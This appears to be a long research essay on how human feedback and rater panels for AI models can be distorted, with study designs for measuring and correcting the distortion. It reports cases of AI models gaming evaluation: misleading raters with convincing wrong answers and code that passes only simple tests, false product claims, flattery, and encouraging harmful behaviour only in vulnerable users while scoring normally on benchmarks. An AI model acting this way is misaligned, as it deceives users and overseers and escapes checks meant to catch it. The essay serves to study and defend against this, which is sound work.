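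### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this directly by comparing people's verdicts with known right answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

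Each evaluator judged work from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. Since the evaluators were new to both models, long experience with one of them can't explain the results:

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
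| Reading, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the Arena reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

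The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on them compared with 540 for earlier programs and writing slightly more tests. But in the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest official tests, and it had learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including ones the evaluators made up. Its code was also more tangled, so mistakes were harder to find by reading. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its faults were easier to spot. In the reading task, the evidence the trained model invented was more believable, and it no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

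### A failed reproduction

Two years later, the reading result looks less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that training had cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to 482. They estimated that the shortened text was not enough to determine the right answer in about 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

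Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This fits the formula above, since a model that can't find out which answer is right can raise its ratings only by becoming more convincing.

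In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues say they meant to simulate flawed supervision. They argue that real raters can't check long articles in a few minutes either, and that popular training software often truncates text. The first point is a reasonable defense of giving the judge limited information, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper had also described its training as standard practice.

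The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behavior, but not the finding that people new to the model accepted about 70% of its wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it remains unknown whether the 28% of answers that their improved model still got wrong had become more convincing. They also found truncated text in roughly a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result on that task.

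A better test is one in which the model does have the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that could see every product's true features, while the simulated customers who rated them could not. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose, but the customers' purchases suited them less and less. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three available were 8K, when none were. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, and in a shopping test, unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and misleading uses of true facts became more common.

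A model can become more persuasive without becoming less honest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behavior, such as fabrication. It also found that combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account made models better behaved and more persuasive. Developers therefore need to know whether a persuasive answer is true, rather than treating its persuasiveness as a bad sign.

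Raters new to a model may be easier to fool than experienced ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people of right or wrong answers on a quiz that paid them for being right. It succeeded more often than paid human persuaders did, but its influence waned over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. If raters learn to discount a model's confidence in the same way, e is negative for the model's confident mistakes, and a developer who trusts the unexposed group would be relying on the raters who are more easily misled.

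### One user in fifty

So far p has been about the same for everyone. Some tactics work only on a few people, and a model that can identify those people may use the tactics only on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots over several rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. Carroll later worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, which doesn't dispute that training on user feedback can go wrong in this way.

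The researchers then let only 2% of the users respond this way, and gave those users background descriptions that hinted at gullibility or dependence. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions included nothing about gullibility. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

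The users were simulated, and 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 2% of them were susceptible, that would be 10 million people.

A small panel of unexposed raters would probably miss the problem. If 2% of people are susceptible, each randomly chosen rater has a 98% chance of not being one of them, and the chance that a panel of 20 includes none is

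0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Two panels out of three would therefore contain nobody whom the chatbot treats badly. For a 95% chance of including at least one such person, the developer would need 149 raters. Even that wouldn't be enough, because a susceptible rater likes the harmful answers and so raises the chatbot's average score.

Having people read other users' conversations, with appropriate privacy protection, is more useful. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would include about 100 with susceptible users, and a reader who isn't susceptible has a good chance of recognizing that a therapist shouldn't recommend drugs. AI judges can do some of this reading. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, they caught open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler behavior. When the researchers used an AI judge to filter problematic conversations out of the training data for a booking task, the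 chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk customers out of booking.

Paid raters are less exposed to persuasion tailored to them, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will score its answer and can learn only what persuades raters on average. Raters who chat with the model themselves are less protected, since they may reveal what kind of person they are.

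### Would newcomers have stopped the GPT-4o update?

The best-known failure of this kind in a real product is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which did well in an A/B test with existing ChatGPT users. That test tracked thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage. According to OpenAI, automated tests of the model's behavior found no problem either. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

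Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI writes that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting, states that the team responsible for the model's tone did find it too sycophantic, and that management approved the release because users in the A/B test came back more often.

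OpenAI afterward added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try certain updates early and give feedback.

A panel of unexposed raters probably wouldn't have caught the problem if OpenAI had only asked them which version they preferred, because people like flattery from the first conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering one, and said they were more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled AIs, one that agreed with them,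 one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

The expert testers were highly exposed. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had internalized its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. They could compare the model with that standard, whereas the users in the A/B test only had to decide whether they liked it.

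Ordinary raters might do better if asked how much a model agrees with them. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who had used one AI for three weeks rated how much it validated and challenged them, and their answers confirmed that the AIs differed as intended. So people can recognize that an AI agrees with them a lot, even though many enjoy it. If OpenAI had asked test users whether the new version agreed with them more than the old one did, it might have had a measure of that agreement to weigh against their approval.

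### Time, evidence and consequences

If raters approve of bad answers because they can't tell the answers are bad, the remedy is to give the raters or the training process better information. The most direct way is to reward correctness where someone can verify it. When Wen and colleagues did this, correctness increased, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment. This method needs gold labels or automatic checks, which don't exist for many qualities of an answer.

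More time helps too. The right answers in the reading task came from people who had no time limit. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. But among them, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those who had none. Raters who use the extra minutes to consult an AI may therefore lose part of the benefit, though this result doesn't settle whether AI assistance can help them check facts.

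Some answers look good until someone acts on them. An immediate rating partly reflects what the rater expects to happen, and the answer itself shapes that expectation. Delayed ratings avoid this by asking again once the consequences are known. Liang and colleagues tested the idea with 200 people, each of whom had to find a product that met a requirement. Participants asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product, which counted as regret. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome:

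| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer going by the first row would have called it a tie. The second row, from the same people a few minutes later, shows a difference of more than a point on a five-point scale.

Consequences may take weeks to appear. By then some raters will have dropped out, and others will have used the model more or changed their standards. Liang and colleagues shortened the wait during training by having a language model simulate what would happen after a customer's purchase and showing the result to an AI rater. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by making overly positive claims.

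A delayed rating helps only if something later shows the rater that the answer was bad, as when the rater discovers that a television lacks 8K resolution. Flattery may never be exposed this way. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the agreeable AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). No participant could have noticed such a small difference and traced it to the AI. The researchers found it only because they had randomly assigned people to the two AIs.

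## Randomizing which raters see the model's suggestions

Many rating tools show raters a model's suggestions. These may help raters catch mistakes they would have missed, but they also pull ratings toward the model's verdict. If the suggestions come from the model under evaluation, or from a closely related one, part of the evaluated model's score reflects its own output. A developer can measure this pull by hiding the suggestions at random and comparing ratings made with and without them. Because the effect is immediate, the comparison can take days instead of months.

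### Hiding suggestions by item or by rater

With item-level assignment, every rater sees suggestions on a random half of the items. Each rater is compared with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some are stricter than others. With rater-level assignment, a random half of the raters see suggestions on every item and the rest never see any.

The two methods give different answers if raters carry lessons over to items without suggestions, as people did in the tissue-sample experiments described earlier. Suppose raters who never see suggestions accept 50% of a model's answers. Raters who see suggestions on half of their items accept 60% of the answers that come with one. They also accept 54% of those that don't, because seeing suggestions has made them more lenient. The item-level comparison gives a suggestion effect of 60 − 54 = 6 points. It misses the exposure effect of 4 points, which raised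 both figures and so cancelled in the subtraction.

Comparing raters who always see suggestions with raters who never do measures both effects. It would show a gap of about ten points, or more if raters learn more from seeing twice as many suggestions. But it needs more raters, because differences in strictness between them no longer cancel out.

A developer can also combine the methods by showing no suggestions to one random group of raters and showing another group suggestions on a random half of its items. This provides all three acceptance rates, which separates the six points from the four. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that how people respond to predictions depends partly on how the experiment is set up and notes that experimenters typically use two levels of randomization when treating one case can affect others. Varying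 the share of items with suggestions would also show whether raters rely on suggestions more when they see them more often.

Researchers have used both methods outside AI rating. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzes a court experiment that randomized, case by case, whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on bail. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at the ICLR conference that randomized, paper by paper, whether reviewers got AI feedback on their reviews. The trial delivered feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. A judge or reviewer who learned something from the AI on one case or paper could apply it to the next, and these comparisons would not measure that effect.

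*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML randomized people instead, assigning 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on language models and 912 to a permissive one. The analysis compared reviews of the same paper from the two groups, so that differences between papers cancelled out. Only reviewers willing to work under either policy could take part, and they were not representative of all reviewers. Some reviewers also used a language model although their policy barred it. Similarly, a developer controls what its rating tool displays, but a rater in the group without suggestions can still open a chatbot in another window.

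The court researchers could compute the algorithm's recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it. A developer should likewise generate and store a suggestion for every item before deciding whether to show it. Without the hidden suggestions, the developer cannot know how often raters would have agreed with the model anyway.

### 410 annotators and the same model's higher score

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 online workers, each of whom took part in only one condition. The main task used 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about community health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers chose which of 20 themes, such as stress and fear or mistrust of vaccines, applied to each excerpt. Five workers labeled each excerpt.

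The control group worked without suggestions. The other three groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked. One saw them as a line of text under the excerpt, another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the answer form.

The table shows how many of GPT-4's themes the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

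| Workers who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms. Overlap at least doubled in all three, so telling people a suggestion came from AI didn't keep them from following it. The highlighted form produced the most unanimous agreement.

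Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 seconds per excerpt in the highlighted form and 78 or 79 seconds in the text forms, compared with 54 seconds without them. Some of the extra time probably went into a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups had to answer. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the test questions that checked this understanding. A rater's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the suggestions have improved the ratings.

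Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as the truth and scored GPT-4 against them. They used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both measures are high. GPT-4 scored an average of 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. Llama, a model from Meta, scored 0.44 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

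In an invented example, a model applies a theme to 25 excerpts and the workers apply it to 26, with 12 in common. Precision is 12/25, recall is 12/26, and F1 is 0.47. If the workers see the model's suggestions and replace eight excerpts that only they chose with eight that only the model chose, they now share 20 excerpts and F1 is 0.78.

A company that labeled its test data by hand for version 1 and with suggestions for version 2 could therefore report a large improvement in a model that had not changed. The labels can also mislead people who use them for other purposes. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers with text suggestions found 19. A health department could easily draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

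None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted workers were not experts, and in a preliminary test, different workers' labels agreed only poorly to moderately. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that the workers overlooked. But a developer can't determine which labels were better by testing GPT-4 against labels it helped to produce.

### Why agreement between raters stops being reassuring

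Developers often check rating quality by measuring how often raters agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that agreement can overstate quality when several raters have seen the same suggestion.

Suppose raters give yes-or-no verdicts and are right 70% of the time on their own. If their errors are independent, two of them agree on 58% of items. Then suppose both see a suggestion that is also right 70% of the time, and each copies it on a random 60% of items and judges the rest alone. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but the two now agree on 73% of items because they often copy the same suggestion, including its mistakes. A developer who tracked only the agreement rate could mistake this 15-point rise for an improvement in accuracy.

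Measuring agreement separately for items with and without suggestions shows whether agreement jumps when raters see suggestions. It doesn't show whether the added agreement is on right or wrong answers.

### Four experts at close range

Experts might be harder to sway than online workers. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview alone and a different one with GPT-4's suggestions. Every interview went to two experts, one in each condition.

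The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Kappa averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one who was interrupted. Schroeder's workers showed the opposite effect on speed, so a developer can't assume in advance whether suggestions will save time.

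Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the rise in agreement, but their test treats paragraphs labeled by the same expert as independent, which they are not. Agreement rose for all four experts, by 3, 19, 34 and 55 points. Treating each expert as one observation gives an average increase of 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 64. The much larger experiment by Schroeder and colleagues makes a real effect likely, but four experts are too few to estimate its size precisely.

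An earlier stage of the study suggests that a model's suggestions can also influence which topics raters consider, which scores alone would not show. In that stage, the same experts drew up lists of topics. The two who received GPT-4's list came up with 14 and 12 topics, most of them from that list, while the two who worked without it produced 14 and 21. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended even though it took up little of the text.

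An AI critique could narrow a rater's attention in the same way. If it lists three faults in an answer, a rater may check those three and not look for others. To test for this, a developer can plant faults in some answers, leave those faults out of the critiques, and compare how often raters find them with and without a critique.

### When following the suggestion is right

So far the experiments have measured how far people move toward a suggestion. Whether they should have moved depends on whether the suggestion was right:

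| | Rater moves toward it | Rater doesn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Useful correction | Missed help |
| Suggestion is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified resistance |

A gap between ratings with and without suggestions combines both cells in the left column. Separating them takes gold labels. If suggestions are right on a share r of items, raise raters' accuracy by g on those items, and lower it by l on the others, the overall change in accuracy is

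r × g − (1 − r) × l.

The same tendency to follow suggestions can therefore improve ratings when the model is good and damage them when it isn't.

An older study with a milder result, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), falls almost entirely in the top row. The researchers randomly divided 21 students into three groups and had them sort tweets by attitude toward pandemic measures. On test tweets that experts had also labeled, students were right 71% of the time without suggestions and 91% of the time with suggestions from a fixed model. In the third group, the researchers retrained the model during the second round on each student's own labels, and accuracy was 83%.

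But the researchers took the test tweets from the same 200 they had used to build the model. For the second group, the model's suggestions were right on 97% of the test tweets, compared with 68% of tweets held back from training. The experiment shows that students benefit from highly accurate suggestions, but it provides less evidence about suggestions of ordinary accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the students kept thinking for themselves. They accepted about 70% of suggestions in both rounds, so their trust didn't visibly grow, and they often corrected the model when it mistook an unrelated tweet for a comment on government policy. Retraining the model on a student's own labels didn't raise the acceptance rate on average, although students varied widely. This is mildly reassuring about short feedback loops, but each student contributed only 70 labels to the retraining. We also can't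 tell from a steady acceptance rate how many of the accepted labels the students would have chosen on their own.

The design of the tool can change how many mistakes raters let through. Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that had supposedly come from an AI. When people had to enter a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. People skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people enthusiastic about it, while extra pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. A rating tool should therefore make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. A developer should also track raters' attitudes toward AI, because the suggestion effect may grow if the skeptics leave.

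### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a suggestion help and which mislead in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters judged whether sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Specially trained raters had already produced gold labels.

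The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right about only 60% of them, so people had a good chance of doing better. The researchers divided their raters into ten groups with no overlap, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives the accuracy of three groups:

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
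|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's 60% accuracy.)

Raters shown the fullest of these displays did very well when the assistant was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. By the formula above, the overall gain was 0.6 × 14.7 − 0.4 × 16, or about 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. If the assistant had been right on less than about 52% of the sentences, the display would have made raters less accurate overall.

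Showing only the search results and quotations worked better, significantly raising accuracy when the assistant was right and making no significant difference when it was wrong. Raters can check a quotation from a website, but they can skip that step if they are also shown a verdict. Even when the verdict was wrong, some of the accompanying quotations may have been useful.

Other remedies were less effective. All the assisted groups had read warnings that the AI could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accurate ratings didn't reduce over-reliance on the fuller display. Showing raters one argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against it avoided over-reliance, but overall accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were long.

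The benefit of the quotations also didn't last. In a later round, unassisted raters got 74.1% of the same sentences right, up from 67.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the assistant's entire output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those without help. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice.

However, the later round didn't isolate the effect of experience. It was open to everyone from the earlier rounds, and people could take part in more than one condition, so some of the "unassisted" raters had probably worked with the assistant before and may have improved partly because of what they learned from it. Whatever the cause, a developer that measures the effect of its suggestions in one round can't use that figure to correct ratings from a later one, so it has to keep hiding some suggestions in every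 round.

### Randomizing what the suggestion recommends

Hiding suggestions from some raters shows how seeing the model's actual output affects ratings. A developer may also want to know how much a rating would change if the model had recommended something else. The developer can't learn this from past ratings. Raters accept more of the answers that a model recommends accepting, but they would do so even without seeing the recommendation, because a good model recommends accepting good answers.

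*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) breaks that link by choosing the predictions at random, a method called intervention testing. Applied to ratings, the tool would flip a coin for each answer to decide whether to display "accept" or "reject". The developer would then compare the share of answers that raters accept in each group. Because the coin flip makes the two groups of answers equally good on average, any difference beyond chance must come from what the tool displayed.

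This experiment directly measures β, the model's influence on ratings in Hardt's equation. The equation gives a rating as a + βh, where h is the model's score. If raters accept 50% of answers when the tool displays "accept" (h = 1) and 40% when it displays "reject" (h = 0), then β is 0.1. The experiment doesn't require waiting for two rounds of retraining or assuming that raters' standards stay the same between them. But it measures only the immediate influence, because the same raters, with the same history, appear in both groups.

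Measuring how much each suggestion changes the acceptance rate also requires a third group that sees no suggestions. If that group accepted 42% of answers, "accept" would be raising the rate by eight points and "reject" would be lowering it by two.

### How many ratings the test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of ratings in each group. If raters accept a share p₀ of answers when the tool displays "reject" and a share p₁ when it displays "accept", then

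N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

The number 3.841 is the value that a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between proportions, must exceed for significance at the 5% level. For acceptance rates of 40% and 50%, the formula gives

N = 3.841 × (1.8 − 0.81) / 0.02 ≈ 190.

A sample of 190 ratings per group is too small for a dependable test. The proof uses the average counts expected in each group and sets the resulting test result equal to the threshold. In a real experiment the counts vary by chance, so about half the time the result would fall below the threshold and the developer would miss a real ten-point effect.

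To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer needs about twice as many ratings. The usual calculation multiplies N by (2.80/1.96)², or 2.04, which gives about 390 per group.

Even this assumes that every rating comes from a different person. In practice each rater supplies many, and a strict rater is strict on most of them. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between raters. If each rater contributes m ratings, all in the same group, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

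1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 ratings per rater and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the developer needs about 1,130 ratings per group.

Item-level assignment avoids this problem. When each rater supplies ratings to both groups, a strict rater lowers both averages equally, and the developer needs only about 350 ratings per group if the suggestions affect all raters alike. The table compares the options for the ten-point effect:

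| Design | Chance of detection | Ratings per group | Raters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per person | about 50% | 190 | 380 |
| One rating per person | 80% | 390 | 780 |
| 20 ratings per person, assigned by rater | 80% | 1,130 | 113 |
| 20 ratings per person, assigned by item | 80% | 350 | 35 |

These numbers apply equally to an experiment that hides suggestions. Rater-level assignment captures the lessons that people carry over to other items, but it requires about three times as many raters. If each person gave 100 ratings instead of 20, the developer would still need about 85 people, and they would have to supply nearly four times as many ratings altogether.

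Beck, Eckman and colleagues planned their experiment with a design effect of 1.25, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.03 for ten items per person. The right value depends on the task, however. Reading a figure from a table depends less on personal standards than judging whether an answer is tactful, so a developer should estimate ρ from its own past ratings.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available budget. They found an example in data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended clothes at random positions on the page. In the full menswear data, position had a weak but statistically significant effect on clicks, but the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A failure to find an effect in a few hundred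 ratings is therefore no evidence that raters ignore suggestions.

The test can also miss a large influence that differs between people. If half of the raters who see the suggestion follow it and the rest react against it by the same amount, their average rating will equal that of the raters who don't see it. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when effects vary, their test can establish that predictions influence outcomes but can't rule out such an influence.

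### The cost of showing random suggestions

Random suggestions are wrong about half the time, whatever the quality of the model. Raters may notice this and start ignoring the suggestions, so the experiment would understate the influence of real ones. Mixing a few random suggestions into many real ones keeps the random ones believable but makes the experiment longer.

Showing raters deliberately wrong suggestions also harms the ratings. Some raters will accept bad answers because of the suggestions, and if those ratings go into training, the next model will learn from mistakes that the developer caused. The developer has to keep them out of the training data and pay for replacements. Hiding genuine suggestions from some raters costs less, since their ratings are still usable and unaffected by the suggestions.

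Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that random predictions may be unethical where the stakes are high. A random recommendation about a medical answer could do harm if anyone acts on the resulting rating. In fairness to raters, a developer should also tell them in advance that some suggestions are experimental and may be wrong, and should not cut their pay or dismiss them for errors those suggestions cause. This notice may make raters more careful than usual, which would again make the measured effect too small.

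A gentler version uses the model's inconsistency. DeepMind's assistant produced up to 50 usable verdicts on each sentence, and on the low-confidence sentences many of them disagreed. On such items, a developer could pick "accept" or "reject" at random and show raters a draft that reaches that verdict, so they would see only suggestions the model might really have made. The result would apply only to borderline items, but those are also the ones on which a suggestion is most likely to decide the rating.

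## Retraining on feedback from people the model has not reached

Measuring a model's influence on its raters doesn't stop that influence from shaping the next version. A developer can prevent this by keeping a holdout group away from the model and retraining only on that group's feedback. The most developed version of this idea comes from medicine, where risk scores cause a similar problem.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, use the example of ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can lower the risk with aspirin. In a deliberately exaggerated illustration, they imagine a group of women with a 60% risk under ordinary care. The score flags them, nearly all of them get aspirin, and only 2% develop the condition. An analyst who refits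 the score to these results will conclude that such women are at low risk. Doctors reassured by the new score then treat fewer such women than they would have with no score, and the risk rises to 70%.

In medicine, doctors act on a high risk score to prevent the outcome it predicts, which makes the prediction wrong. In Hardt's model of influenced ratings, a high score raises the ratings people give, so the prediction partly comes true. In both cases, the next model learns its predecessor's effect as if it were a fact about the world. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes a simulation with data from 130,000 critical care admissions, in which retraining reduced a mortality model's specificity, its ability to recognize patients who will survive, by 9 to 39 percent.

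### How a holdout works

Toward the end of a score's period of use, the hospital picks a random holdout group of patients and calculates no score for them. Doctors treat these patients using their own judgment and can still prescribe aspirin. Analysts fit the next score to data from this group alone, and doctors then use that score for everyone except the next holdout group. Choosing the group late in the period keeps the data recent.

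The method was designed for risk scores, and using it for human feedback on AI is an extension by analogy. A developer could hold out people, who would not work with the model until they rate its answers, or hold out items, by hiding the model's suggestions on a random share of them. Only holding out people prevents exposure effects as well as suggestion effects. However, reading the model's answers in order to rate them is itself exposure, so the developer needs new raters for each round of retraining. This problem mostly doesn't arise in medicine, because a pregnancy provides only one outcome, while a rater can provide thousands of ratings.

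The held-out people also have to give feedback whether or not they feel strongly. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study organizations that learn outcomes only for the people they accept, as a lender learns only whether its own borrowers repay. They show that retraining on the observed cases alone can misguide the updates, so the loop may no longer settle. A holdout in which only the most enthusiastic users click a heart would similarly lack feedback from everyone else. It is better to pay a random sample of the group for ratings.

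### Why influenced ratings can't replace a holdout

One round of influenced ratings can't be separated into people's own opinions and the model's influence. If the model scores an item 0.8 and its users also rate it 0.8, people might rate it 0.4 without the model if the influence β is 0.5, or 0.72 if β is 0.1. More ratings from the same users won't show which is correct.

Knowing how much the model helps overall doesn't solve this. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that even if analysts knew exactly how a score's average benefit depends on its accuracy, they would have only one equation about averages. Many different sets of risks satisfy that equation, because the risk they want to recover can differ for every kind of patient.

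Patients who had a score but received no aspirin can't stand in for patients who had no score, because ordinary care without a score includes aspirin for some patients. Recording who got aspirin is of limited help, because doctors also act on things the records leave out, and the score changes which of these patients they treat. Similarly, in AI feedback, the ratings in which a rater overruled the model's suggestion don't show what raters in general would have said unaided, because they come disproportionately from items where the model was obviously wrong and from raters who distrust it.

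Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept some ready-made holdouts, such as the patients of doctors who never adopted the score, as long as both groups are typical. A developer might similarly use a country where it hasn't launched its assistant as a holdout, if people there want the same things from an answer as its current users do.

### Cost growth with and without a holdout

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare strategies by how many more bad outcomes each produces than a score that matched the uninfluenced risk exactly. Let N be the number of cases in a unit of time. With a well-chosen holdout, the total number of excess bad outcomes grows no faster than the order of N^(2/3). If the hospital never updates the score, or refits it to patients whom the score has influenced, the total grows at least in proportion to N. For large N, eight times as many patients then mean about four times as many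 excess bad outcomes with a holdout and at least about eight times as many without one.

The difference arises because more data reduces random error but not bias. A biased score does the same harm, on average, to each additional patient. With a holdout, a larger population makes it worthwhile to hold out more people and update more often. In the best plan, the size of each holdout and the number of updates both grow as N^(1/3), so the number of people who go without a score grows as their product, N^(2/3).

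If a developer releases new versions on a fixed schedule, the loss grows in proportion to N even with a holdout, because people's standards drift between releases and every user bears some of the resulting error. The holdout still has an advantage. As N grows, its loss approaches that of a hypothetical developer who could observe uninfluenced outcomes without withholding anything from anyone. The losses from the other strategies remain larger than that by a constant factor.

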